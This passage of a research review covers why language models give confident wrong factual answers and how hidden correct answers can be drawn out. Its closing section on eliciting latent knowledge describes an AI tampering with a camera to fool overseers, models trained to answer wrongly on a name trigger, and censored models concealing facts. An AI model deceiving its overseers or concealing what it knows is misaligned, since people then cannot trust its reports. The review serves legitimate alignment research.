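(The formula for semantic entropy in the paper averages the log probabilities of the groups without weighting them by size. Taken literally, it gives a 95–5 split a score of 1.52 and an even split 0.69, so it would rate the more lopsided model as less certain.)

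Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were noise. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. A question that produces a confident error under one introduction is therefore more likely to produce one under the other. But any stable property of the questions would produce some overlap, so this doesn't show that confident errors have a distinct cause.

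### Does the wording cause these errors?

A story about a weak student may invite wrong answers, since a model continuing it could write what the student would say. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore added ordinary requests for help and explicit requests for accuracy, but the errors persisted. After an instruction to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral-7B changed its location for the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The three base models got about 4–6% of the known TriviaQA facts wrong, and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. With the everyday prompts, 9–43% of such errors counted as certain.

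The introduction made little difference to the error rate. On TriviaQA, Gemma got 3.7% of known facts wrong with the everyday prompts and 4.2% with the story about Alice and Bob. All these prompts contain one worked example, while the test for knowledge had three. Many of the errors might come from having two fewer examples, regardless of the introduction.

The Arctic fox looks like a competing association, but one that was just as strong in the original prompt, when the model answered "polar bear" six times out of six. The new prompt must therefore have changed the balance between the two. If competing associations common in web text caused these errors, different models should also fail on many of the same questions. On facts that both models knew, the errors of any two models overlapped by only 9–16%, compared with the 2–7% we'd expect if they failed independently. Shared associations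 may therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most.

These errors are also a small part of the total. Llama-3.1-8B passed the knowledge test on 66% of the TriviaQA questions and got about 5% of those wrong with the everyday prompts. On another 31% of the questions, it never answered correctly in the knowledge test. Errors on known facts therefore make up about a tenth of all its errors, and confident errors on known facts make up roughly 1–4%.

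The real share of confident errors about encoded facts could be much larger. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, treats a fact as unknown if none of the model's six replies is right. But five random samples without a right answer are compatible with that answer having a probability of up to 45%, and Gekhman and colleagues found signs that models know some answers that didn't appear in 1,000 samples. If a model named Sydney as Australia's capital every time, the fact would be classed as unknown even if the model could supply "Canberra" in the middle of an encyclopedia article. The method therefore excludes the most consistent errors about encoded facts.

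Simhi and colleagues support their classification with an intervention. They computed the average difference between the internal states for right and wrong answers in 48 attention heads, then added a multiple of it to the states on new TriviaQA questions. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the errors on supposedly unknown ones, which suggests that the two groups differ. But making the same adjustment to every question can't supply a missing fact, so the 5–7% must be lucky guesses or facts that the knowledge test missed.

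### What this does to error detection

A common safeguard is to have a model abstain when its confidence is low. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured how many confident errors several safeguards caught. Special prompts, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, caught the fewest. Methods based on confidence did somewhat better, and linear probes on the 15th layer did best. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on the existing methods by 1–5%.

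Confidence-based methods were almost certain to do poorly, because the researchers had chosen these errors for their high confidence. The result for probes is more informative because it suggests that a model's internal state can differ between a confident error and a correct answer even when the output probabilities look alike.

### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a group of errors that probes can hardly detect. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed, which shows how heavily the answer depended on the name. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

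Their illustration of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that training text often mentions together with Obama. For an unassociated error, they use an obscure name, Brenda Johnston, and the guess "Portland". (They also give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of correct recall. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the association seems to have misled the researchers too.)

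Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, and they mostly involved well-known people. For the most popular group of subjects, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular group, the figures were 1% and 94%.

In LLaMA, associated errors resembled correct answers at every step of recall. The state at the person's name was about as large, attention carried about as much from it to the last position, and the output was similarly concentrated on a few tokens. In unassociated errors, less information about the subject reached the last position. The states there stayed more similar across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. The model also spread its probability over more names.

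Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the results for LLaMA, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last position's final state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
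| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe for Mistral scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true.

The way they sorted the errors probably exaggerates the contrast. They chose errors that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do, which guaranteed some resemblance to recall, as they acknowledge for the attention measurements. Blocking the subject also tends to change a concentrated distribution more than a flat one, so the associated group probably contains many of the most confident errors. That would help explain why probability can't distinguish these errors from correct answers. The best probes still did better than chance, so the states contain some information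 related to truth.

Teaching a model to decline had similar limits. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unassociated errors, along with correct answers it was meant to keep giving, LLaMA declined to answer 82% of new questions from the unassociated group. It declined only 28% of those from the associated group, and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for the associated group to only 33%.

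Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the models had encoded the right answers. In *HACK*, the models had passed such a test, which might help explain why probes did better there. A model that has encoded "polar bear" may be in a different state when it writes "Arctic fox" than a model that hasn't encoded the right answer. The two studies also used different prompts and questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

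### Strong associations

The simplest explanation for confident errors is that a strong association produces a concentrated output whether or not the association is true. In the associative memory described earlier, you can't tell from Sydney's high score that it came from the wrong cue. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors resemble correct recall, which fits this explanation well.

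A confident wrong answer requires a strong wrong association but not interference, since a model that never learned where Obama was born can also answer "Chicago." The overshadowing experiments come closest to showing interference, but nobody has tested whether weakening the wrong associations would correct Cheang and colleagues' associated errors.

### Familiar names

Another explanation is that recognising a name may lead a model to answer even when it doesn't know the requested fact. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. Features that respond to known entities suppress this refusal, according to a summary in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. The post adds that other researchers found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B and confirmed their effect by intervention.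 A model could therefore recognise Australia, stop declining, and give an answer that is only a guess.

This would help explain why associated errors are more common for famous people, but not why the model gives one wrong answer rather than another. The forum post also describes a model that, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Familiarity with the tower may explain why the model answers, but the choice of Dubai must have another cause.

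Familiarity can't be the whole cause of high probability either. Cheang and colleagues found that base models, which haven't been trained to decline, still made associated errors with concentrated outputs. In the studies by Simhi and colleagues, the model answered the same question correctly in some prompts and wrongly in others, so the familiarity of the name can't explain the change. The familiarity mechanism doesn't require interference, because the model only needs to recognise the subject and lack a reliable answer.

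### The reward for guessing

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that training encourages confident guesses over expressions of doubt. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

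The same scoring also encourages a model to give the same answer in every sample. Suppose that, over many questions, a model's best guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess is right the other 40%. If it samples the two guesses in those proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gives its best guess. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving its best guess, even though that guess is wrong 40% of the time. This can happen without interference, but it would also make an answer that won through interference look more certain.

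Gao and colleagues looked inside six models for a tendency to guess. Using fewer than one in a thousand neurons (the individual units of the MLPs), they could tell wrong TriviaQA answers from right ones with 70–84% accuracy. The same number of random neurons gave 56–68%. When they amplified the neurons associated with errors, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises and to give up correct answers when challenged. The models also complied more often with harmful requests.

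The neurons therefore seem to promote going along with the user, which fits the guessing explanation better than competition between two particular facts. They also predicted errors in the base models, so later training can't be the only source of the tendency. However, on questions about invented things, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons.

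### How often current models answer wrongly

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark run by the research company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. At its launch, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The benchmark doesn't penalise abstaining, so by the rule above, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

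Late-2026 models do much better, even though the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% that it doesn't get right. The benchmark calls this share the hallucination rate:

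wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the older questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but a drop this large must come mainly from the newer models abstaining more often, since the rate excludes every question a model gets right. LFM3-1.7B, a model far too small to store most of the facts, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

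Abstaining more often can reduce a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was right 67.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 65.4%, but the newer model also had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% compared with 63.6%. These figures mean that Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones. Fable 5 may therefore have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. Anthropic reports the same trade-off for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

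The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. It doesn't show whether the model had encoded the right answer, or whether the wrong one would appear in every sample or only in one of three. A low rate can also hide failures of recall, because a model that has encoded Canberra but declines to answer lowers its rate. To count confident errors about encoded facts, someone would have to repeat the questions a model gets wrong and test each fact in a richer context, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages.

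## Ways to bring out the missing answer

A model may say that Sydney is Australia's capital, then answer Canberra after some intervention. The method that worked is a clue to what was missing. A hint such as "it starts with C" may help the model retrieve the capital, or it may only narrow down the guesses. Letting the model think first, training it or changing how it picks its words gives away less, because none of these methods involves mentioning the answer.

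### The first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave models a definition and asked for the word. They tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. They left out proper names and paraphrased the dictionary definitions, so that a model couldn't complete an entry it had memorised. Each model had 21 tries at each word, one greedy and 20 sampled. Depending on the model, all 21 tries failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

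The researchers then asked for the failed words again, with and without a hint. The hint was the first letter in English and the first character in Chinese. These are the shares of failed words that came up at least once in about 20 new tries:

| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

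In the clearest case, Qwen2.5-72B was asked to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without input from others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never gave that answer without the letter or with a wrong one.

A simple filter could produce the same numbers, even though they look like the result of a competitor blocking the word. If the model gave "isolationism" a probability of 97%, "unilateralism" 0.5%, and all other words beginning with "u" a combined 0.05%, "unilateralism" would usually not appear in 20 samples. Discarding every word that doesn't begin with "u" would raise its probability to 91% without the model retrieving anything new. The model would still have to prefer "unilateralism" to the other words beginning with "u", which is some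 evidence that it links the word to the definition.

The letter also rules out "isolationism" along with thousands of other words, so we can't tell from its success whether "isolationism" in particular was blocking the answer. A separate run came closer to testing this. The researchers told the model that "isolationism" was wrong and let it give the right word, say the word was on the tip of its tongue, or say it didn't know. It said it didn't know, so ruling out the competitor wasn't enough to bring out the answer in this case.

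### Retrieval or search

Xia and colleagues call the rival explanation constrained search, in which the model looks through its stored words for one that fits both the definition and the letter. They tried to rule this out with two kinds of decoy.

The first was an invented word with its own definition. Given its first letter, the models produced the word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese ones, so they weren't assembling answers from the hint. But the models were prompted for a real word, and a search through stored words would never find an invented one.

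The second was a decoy, a real word that roughly fits the definition but is wrong. Given the decoy's first letter, the four models in this test produced the decoy for 14–21% of the English items. Given the right word's first letter, they produced the right word for 53–73% of the same items. A search for words that fit the definition would also favour the right word, since it fits better, so the fairest comparison uses only right words and decoys that fit about equally well. In that comparison, the models produced the right English word 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. The 29-point margin is imprecise (95% interval 8 to 48) because it rests on 44 items. In Chinese, the two rates were 32% and 31%.

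Retrieval may explain some of the English result, but a letter and a well-fitting definition alone produce a wrong word a third of the time.

Some definitions fit several words, so the letter may help only by showing which one the researchers want. Three annotators checked 640 English items and judged by majority vote that 330 have a single right answer. The correct letter raised success by about 50 points both on those items and on the other 310. If it helped mainly by resolving ambiguity, the gain should have been larger on the ambiguous items.

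Recognising a word beforehand made less difference than one might expect. When given the correct letter, models produced 63% of the English words they had picked from four options and 49% of those they had failed to pick.

The Chinese results are weaker throughout, even though a first character reveals more than a first letter. The Chinese words were harder to begin with, and they come from a Taiwanese dictionary while the frequency counts come from mainland China. Part of the difference between the languages may therefore come from the word lists.

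### The same hint on facts

Capitals and other facts are closer to the Sydney error than dictionary words are. Xia and colleagues ran the same test in four models on 300 facts: 120 capitals, 90 chemical elements and 90 two-digit multiplications. When a model had failed to give an answer it could recognise, supplying the right first letter or digit brought out the answer in 2.0% of cases, compared with 1.3% for a wrong one.

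Each model failed on 96 to 101 of the 300, whether it had 7 billion parameters or 72 billion. These counts vary so little and are so close to 90 that most of the failures were probably multiplications. Knowing that a product begins with 3 doesn't help much in working it out, and the researchers explain the result by saying that a model can compute a product but has to remember a word. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether the hint helps with facts such as capitals. The errors that Sok and colleagues corrected by supplying the first token are better evidence, though a first token can reveal much more of an answer than a first letter.

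### Thinking before answering

A model that writes out its thoughts gets no outside information, so a success is better evidence that the answer came from its weights. In the word test, models told to think step by step found 35% of the missing English words within five samples, compared with 4% in five plain retries. In Chinese, the figures were 7% and 1.5%. The gain is smaller on ordinary trivia. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) found that step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TriviaQA score from 75.6% to 81.2%.

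Recalling a simple fact, such as the capital of Australia, doesn't take several steps, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason in three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. The study used 2,000 factual questions, nearly all needing only one step, and drew up to 100 answers to each. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study of hidden knowledge.

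With thinking on, more questions got at least one right answer than with thinking off, however many samples the researchers drew, and the gap often widened as they drew more. The gap should have shrunk if thinking only made already likely answers more likely. In their own tests, Calderon and colleagues found that the gains from thinking did not come mainly from more varied answers, which could raise the chance that at least one is right.

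One mechanism is extra computation. When a model answers at once, it must retrieve the answer in a single pass through its layers. Each additional token before the answer adds another pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed. To isolate the effect of this computation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match their length. The filler raised the accuracy of single answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which covers the same four relations as the 2025 study. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from switching the model into thinking mode.

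Real thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. By that comparison, filler accounts for most of the gain when the model answers once, but it falls further short of real thinking when the model has many tries. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The filler sentence contains nothing about the question, so the result is hard to explain unless the fact was already in the model's weights. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking, but correctly answered 2018 with either real thoughts or long filler. The experiment doesn't show whether the added computation strengthened the right answer or weakened the wrong one, but comparing the two answers' logits with short and long filler would.

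### Priming with related facts

The other mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thoughts and deleted any that restated the question or gave away the answer. Then they switched thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked much better than an empty statement repeated to the same length.

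For example, with thinking turned off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned on, it listed all ten kings in its thoughts. When the researchers deleted the tenth king from the model's own list and supplied the other nine, it correctly answered Birendra. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list of nine makes the question easier because the model only has to name the king who came next.

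A weakness of this design is that the facts come from thoughts in which the model may already have found the answer, and what it wrote afterwards may depend on that answer. For example, a remark about Birendra's brother could point to Birendra without naming him as the tenth king. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentions the answer, the list helped less but still worked clearly better than the filler. The deletion removes the most obvious leak, but not facts that point to the answer indirectly. A stricter test would use only the facts that the model wrote before the answer first appeared.

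Priming can also mislead the model, because it may recall something false. Gekhman and colleagues had another run of Gemini, with web search, check every fact in every thought:

| Facts in the model's thoughts | SimpleQA-Verified, answers correct | EntityQuestions, answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably produce both false facts and false answers, which would create a gap even if the false facts did no harm. The gap was much smaller when the researchers compared thoughts about the same question. The regression line relating the two success rates had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Part of the shortfall from 1 could be noise, because estimating the rates from small samples lowers the slope, and some questions had as few as ten thoughts of a kind.

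Keeping only reasoning traces whose facts are correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this requires a fact-checker with web search, and anyone with that could look up the answer directly.

### Rewarding right answers

Thinking takes time on every question. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve recall permanently by training models to answer immediately. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Another model gave each answer 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

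For every question, the model gives five answers, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average of the five. If one answer is right, its relative score is about +2 and each wrong answer gets about −0.5. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all five are wrong, their relative scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

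The researchers removed test questions that asked about any fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the tested answers during this training. These are the accuracies before and after, in per cent:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
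| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain from training is 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA, where training did not help. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well on Natural Questions as the untrained 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 34.6%. Training raised the larger model's score to 49.6%.

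To see which errors training corrected, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question beforehand and counted the correct ones. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of the errors where 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, and about 84% where at least 65 were. It also corrected 6–13% of the errors where no sample was correct. The correct answers to those questions could still have had a probability of up to 2.3% before training, but that probability had to increase greatly for them to become the model's first choice.

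The pass@k curves are consistent with this. Models did as well with one or two samples after training as they had with 16 or 32 before it. With 256 samples, they did nearly as well before training as after. Yang and colleagues conclude that training raises the probability of answers the model already had a small chance of giving, instead of adding new ones. The curves with and without thinking stayed apart up to 100 samples, but that comparison used different models and mostly different questions.

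The most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right gave 31%. The model attempts each question 40 times during training, so a correct answer with a probability of 1% has about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once, and training then reinforces it.

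### Could it be better guessing?

The held-out questions cover different facts from the training questions, so the models must have learned something general. It could be a better way of retrieving facts, but it could also be a better way of guessing or of wording answers so that the marker accepts them.

The marking affects the measured gain more than Yang and colleagues suggest. They had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The automatic marker accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a rise of 14, while the people judged 56 and 64 to be right, a rise of 8. The marker never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 right ones before training and 5 after. The samples are small, but they suggest that a good part of the measured gain comes from right answers becoming easier for the marker to recognise.

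A model can improve on PopQA by guessing better, because the questions follow 16 templates. If it learns which occupations or countries are common answers, it will be right more often without recalling anything. For comparison, the researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, which produced 73–96% of the gain from reinforcement learning on PopQA. The tested facts weren't in the training set, so fine-tuning must have taught something like the typical answers. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning gave hardly any gain, so better guessing is a poor explanation for the largest improvements.

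The reward also favours guessing over abstaining, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained. They don't compare the errors that training repaired with the right answers it broke, although almost any change to a model will fix some errors by luck. Repair rates for questions about events after a model's training ended would show how much luck contributes.

The method failed on SimpleQA. The lowest repair rate for apparently unreachable answers on Natural Questions was 6%, and repairing that share of the errors on SimpleQA would have roughly doubled the scores. The researchers blame scarce rewards, because a model that is almost never right has little to learn from. But training on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't help on SimpleQA either. The models may not have encoded most of those facts, in which case the method had no answer to bring out.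 Or some of the repairs on Natural Questions may have been good guesses, and SimpleQA's answers can't be guessed.

Much of the gain on Natural Questions probably comes from better recall. The improvement carries over from one dataset to another, and it depends strongly on how often the right answer came up before. Neither result shows whether interference caused the original errors, because this training makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely at the same time.

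### Contrasting layers

Some methods leave the weights alone and change only how the model picks a word. The best known is DoLa (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023), which is based on the observation that the right answer often gains probability in the later layers of the network. In the paper's example, a question about the capital of Washington state, Seattle is about equally probable in every layer, while the correct answer, Olympia, becomes more probable in the later ones.

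DoLa reads an early layer through the unembedding, as the logit lens does, and subtracts each token's log probability there from its log probability at the end. That amounts to dividing the final probability by the early one and rescaling. With invented values for the early layer, the Australian example becomes:

| City | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
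| Canberra | 0.24 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

For each word, the method chooses the candidate layer that differs most from the final layer. Like CoDA, the remedy for overshadowing, it has a cut-off, so it can only bring out answers the model already considers fairly likely. Here, a token's final probability must be at least a tenth of the top token's. If Sydney had a probability of 0.95, Canberra would need at least 0.095 to be eligible, but it could have at most 0.05.

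Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa gained 12 to 17 points for the first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) also reports gains for models of this kind. On one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 25.3% to 34.6% and Mistral-7B from 30.8% to 35.1%. Both are base models, and they were choosing among supplied answers, which is easier than recalling one.

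For instruction-tuned models answering factual questions, the gain almost disappears. In *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), DoLa raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 67.0% to 67.3% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.3% on Natural Questions. Sun wrote a new version of DoLa for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried seven settings on 200 TruthfulQA questions. All seven scored below greedy decoding, the best by one point, or two questions.

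Yu and colleagues found a likely reason why DoLa leaves Sydney as the most probable answer. The early layers that DoLa selects give nearly every token the same probability. Their average entropy was 11.75, close to the maximum of about 11.76 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. DoLa divides the final probabilities by these early ones, and dividing by nearly equal numbers barely changes their order.

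Their own method compares the full model with a copy that skips a few layers, chosen because removing them most reduces the model's factual accuracy. The copy's mistakes are more useful because its predictions are closer to the full model's. On average, 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.4 for the early layers. Even so, the method gained only about half a point on each of the two factual tests. A better contrast doesn't seem to help much when the right answer is far behind the competing one.

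### Voting

Another common method is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent. Voting reduces random variation, so it helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but it lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common. If a model answers Sydney 70% of the time and Canberra 30%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote over three samples 22%, and a vote over 15 samples 5%.

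Yang and colleagues saw no meaningful change in factual accuracy between 8 and 64 votes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science questions tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy could be used to identify the questions on which to avoid voting.

Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven ways of weighting votes in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none beat an unweighted vote after correction for the number of tests. This is to be expected if the model is confident in the competing answer.

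Choosing among a model's samples can help only if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples on each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time. Asking the same model to reason further rarely overturned the vote. Having it write programs worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree on a different answer, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. This method suits mathematics because a program can calculate the answer independently of the vote, but it can't calculate a fact such as who played bass in Love and Money.

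### What each method needs

Several of these methods work only for someone who already has the answer, or part of it:

| Method | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| First-letter hint | The right answer's first letter |
| Raising the answer in the final state | The right answer's first token |
| Keeping thoughts with correct facts | A fact-checker with web search |
| Reinforcement learning | Right answers to thousands of other questions |
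| Reranking with a probe | Marked answers to other questions |
| DoLa | Some test questions for choosing the layers |
| Thinking, voting, masking words (CoDA) | Nothing |

Thinking and reinforcement learning are the strongest of the methods that don't need the answer, and they can be combined. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't reason as well as they could on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

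A program could try the first-letter hint with all 26 letters, but it would then have to choose among up to 26 candidates. For Australia's capital, "C" might bring out Canberra, but "S" would still bring out Sydney and "M" Melbourne. Voting fails at this choice, and probes have so far gained only a few points.

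## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Anyone can look up the capital of Australia. Some AI safety researchers worry about questions that people can't check, where a model may have worked out the answer but give a different one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center. They wanted to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a person looking at the same evidence would believe.

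### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

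To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to infer that the camera will stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People could train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it stays accurate on complicated ones.

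Two different reporters would give identical answers in that training, as long as people label every case correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal representation of the room into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. If people make labelling mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them. Once someone tampers with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera, that produce the same footage, so the simulator has to give the same answers in both.

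*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, labeling each judgment with the evaluator's quality, and then asking the model for an ideal evaluator's judgment. This would produce a translator only if the model extrapolates to the truth rather than to what a more careful human would judge.

The SmartVault predictor must use the fact about the camera to get the footage right, so that fact is active in the run that produces the output. But when a model answers "Sydney", Canberra may play no part in the run. Recall errors are also simpler in one respect, because the model and the user both have the word "Canberra", whereas the SmartVault predictor might store what is at each point in space and have nothing that corresponds directly to "the diamond".

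### Three reasons for a gap

A model's output can differ from what it has encoded because recall failed, because the model is imitating someone, or because training taught it to conceal the answer. These causes can look the same in a single reply, but they lead to different predictions:

| | Failed recall | Imitation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Find the answer if it isn't too improbable | Mostly repeat what the imitated speaker would say | Find the answer if the suppression is incomplete |
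| Hints and context | Help retrieval | Help if they change whose words the model is writing | Help if they take the model out of the situation where it learned to conceal |
| Probes | May favour the competitor | Should favour the truth | Should favour the truth, unless training changed the internal states too |
| Requests or rewards for honesty | Change little | Help if they favour truth over approval | Should help most |

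The clearest evidence on imitation comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to score false claims that these figures would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the fine-tuning raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. A change in what a model asserts may or may not come with a large change in its probe scores.

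Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob. The best probe, trained only on prompts containing Alice, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance when applied to prompts containing Bob. On questions harder than those it was trained on, it recovered 75%.

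Concealment is harder to study because researchers usually have to create it themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Chinese models that already censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer accurately. The researchers asked 90 questions about such topics ten times each and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's replies contained 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, its replies contained 73%.

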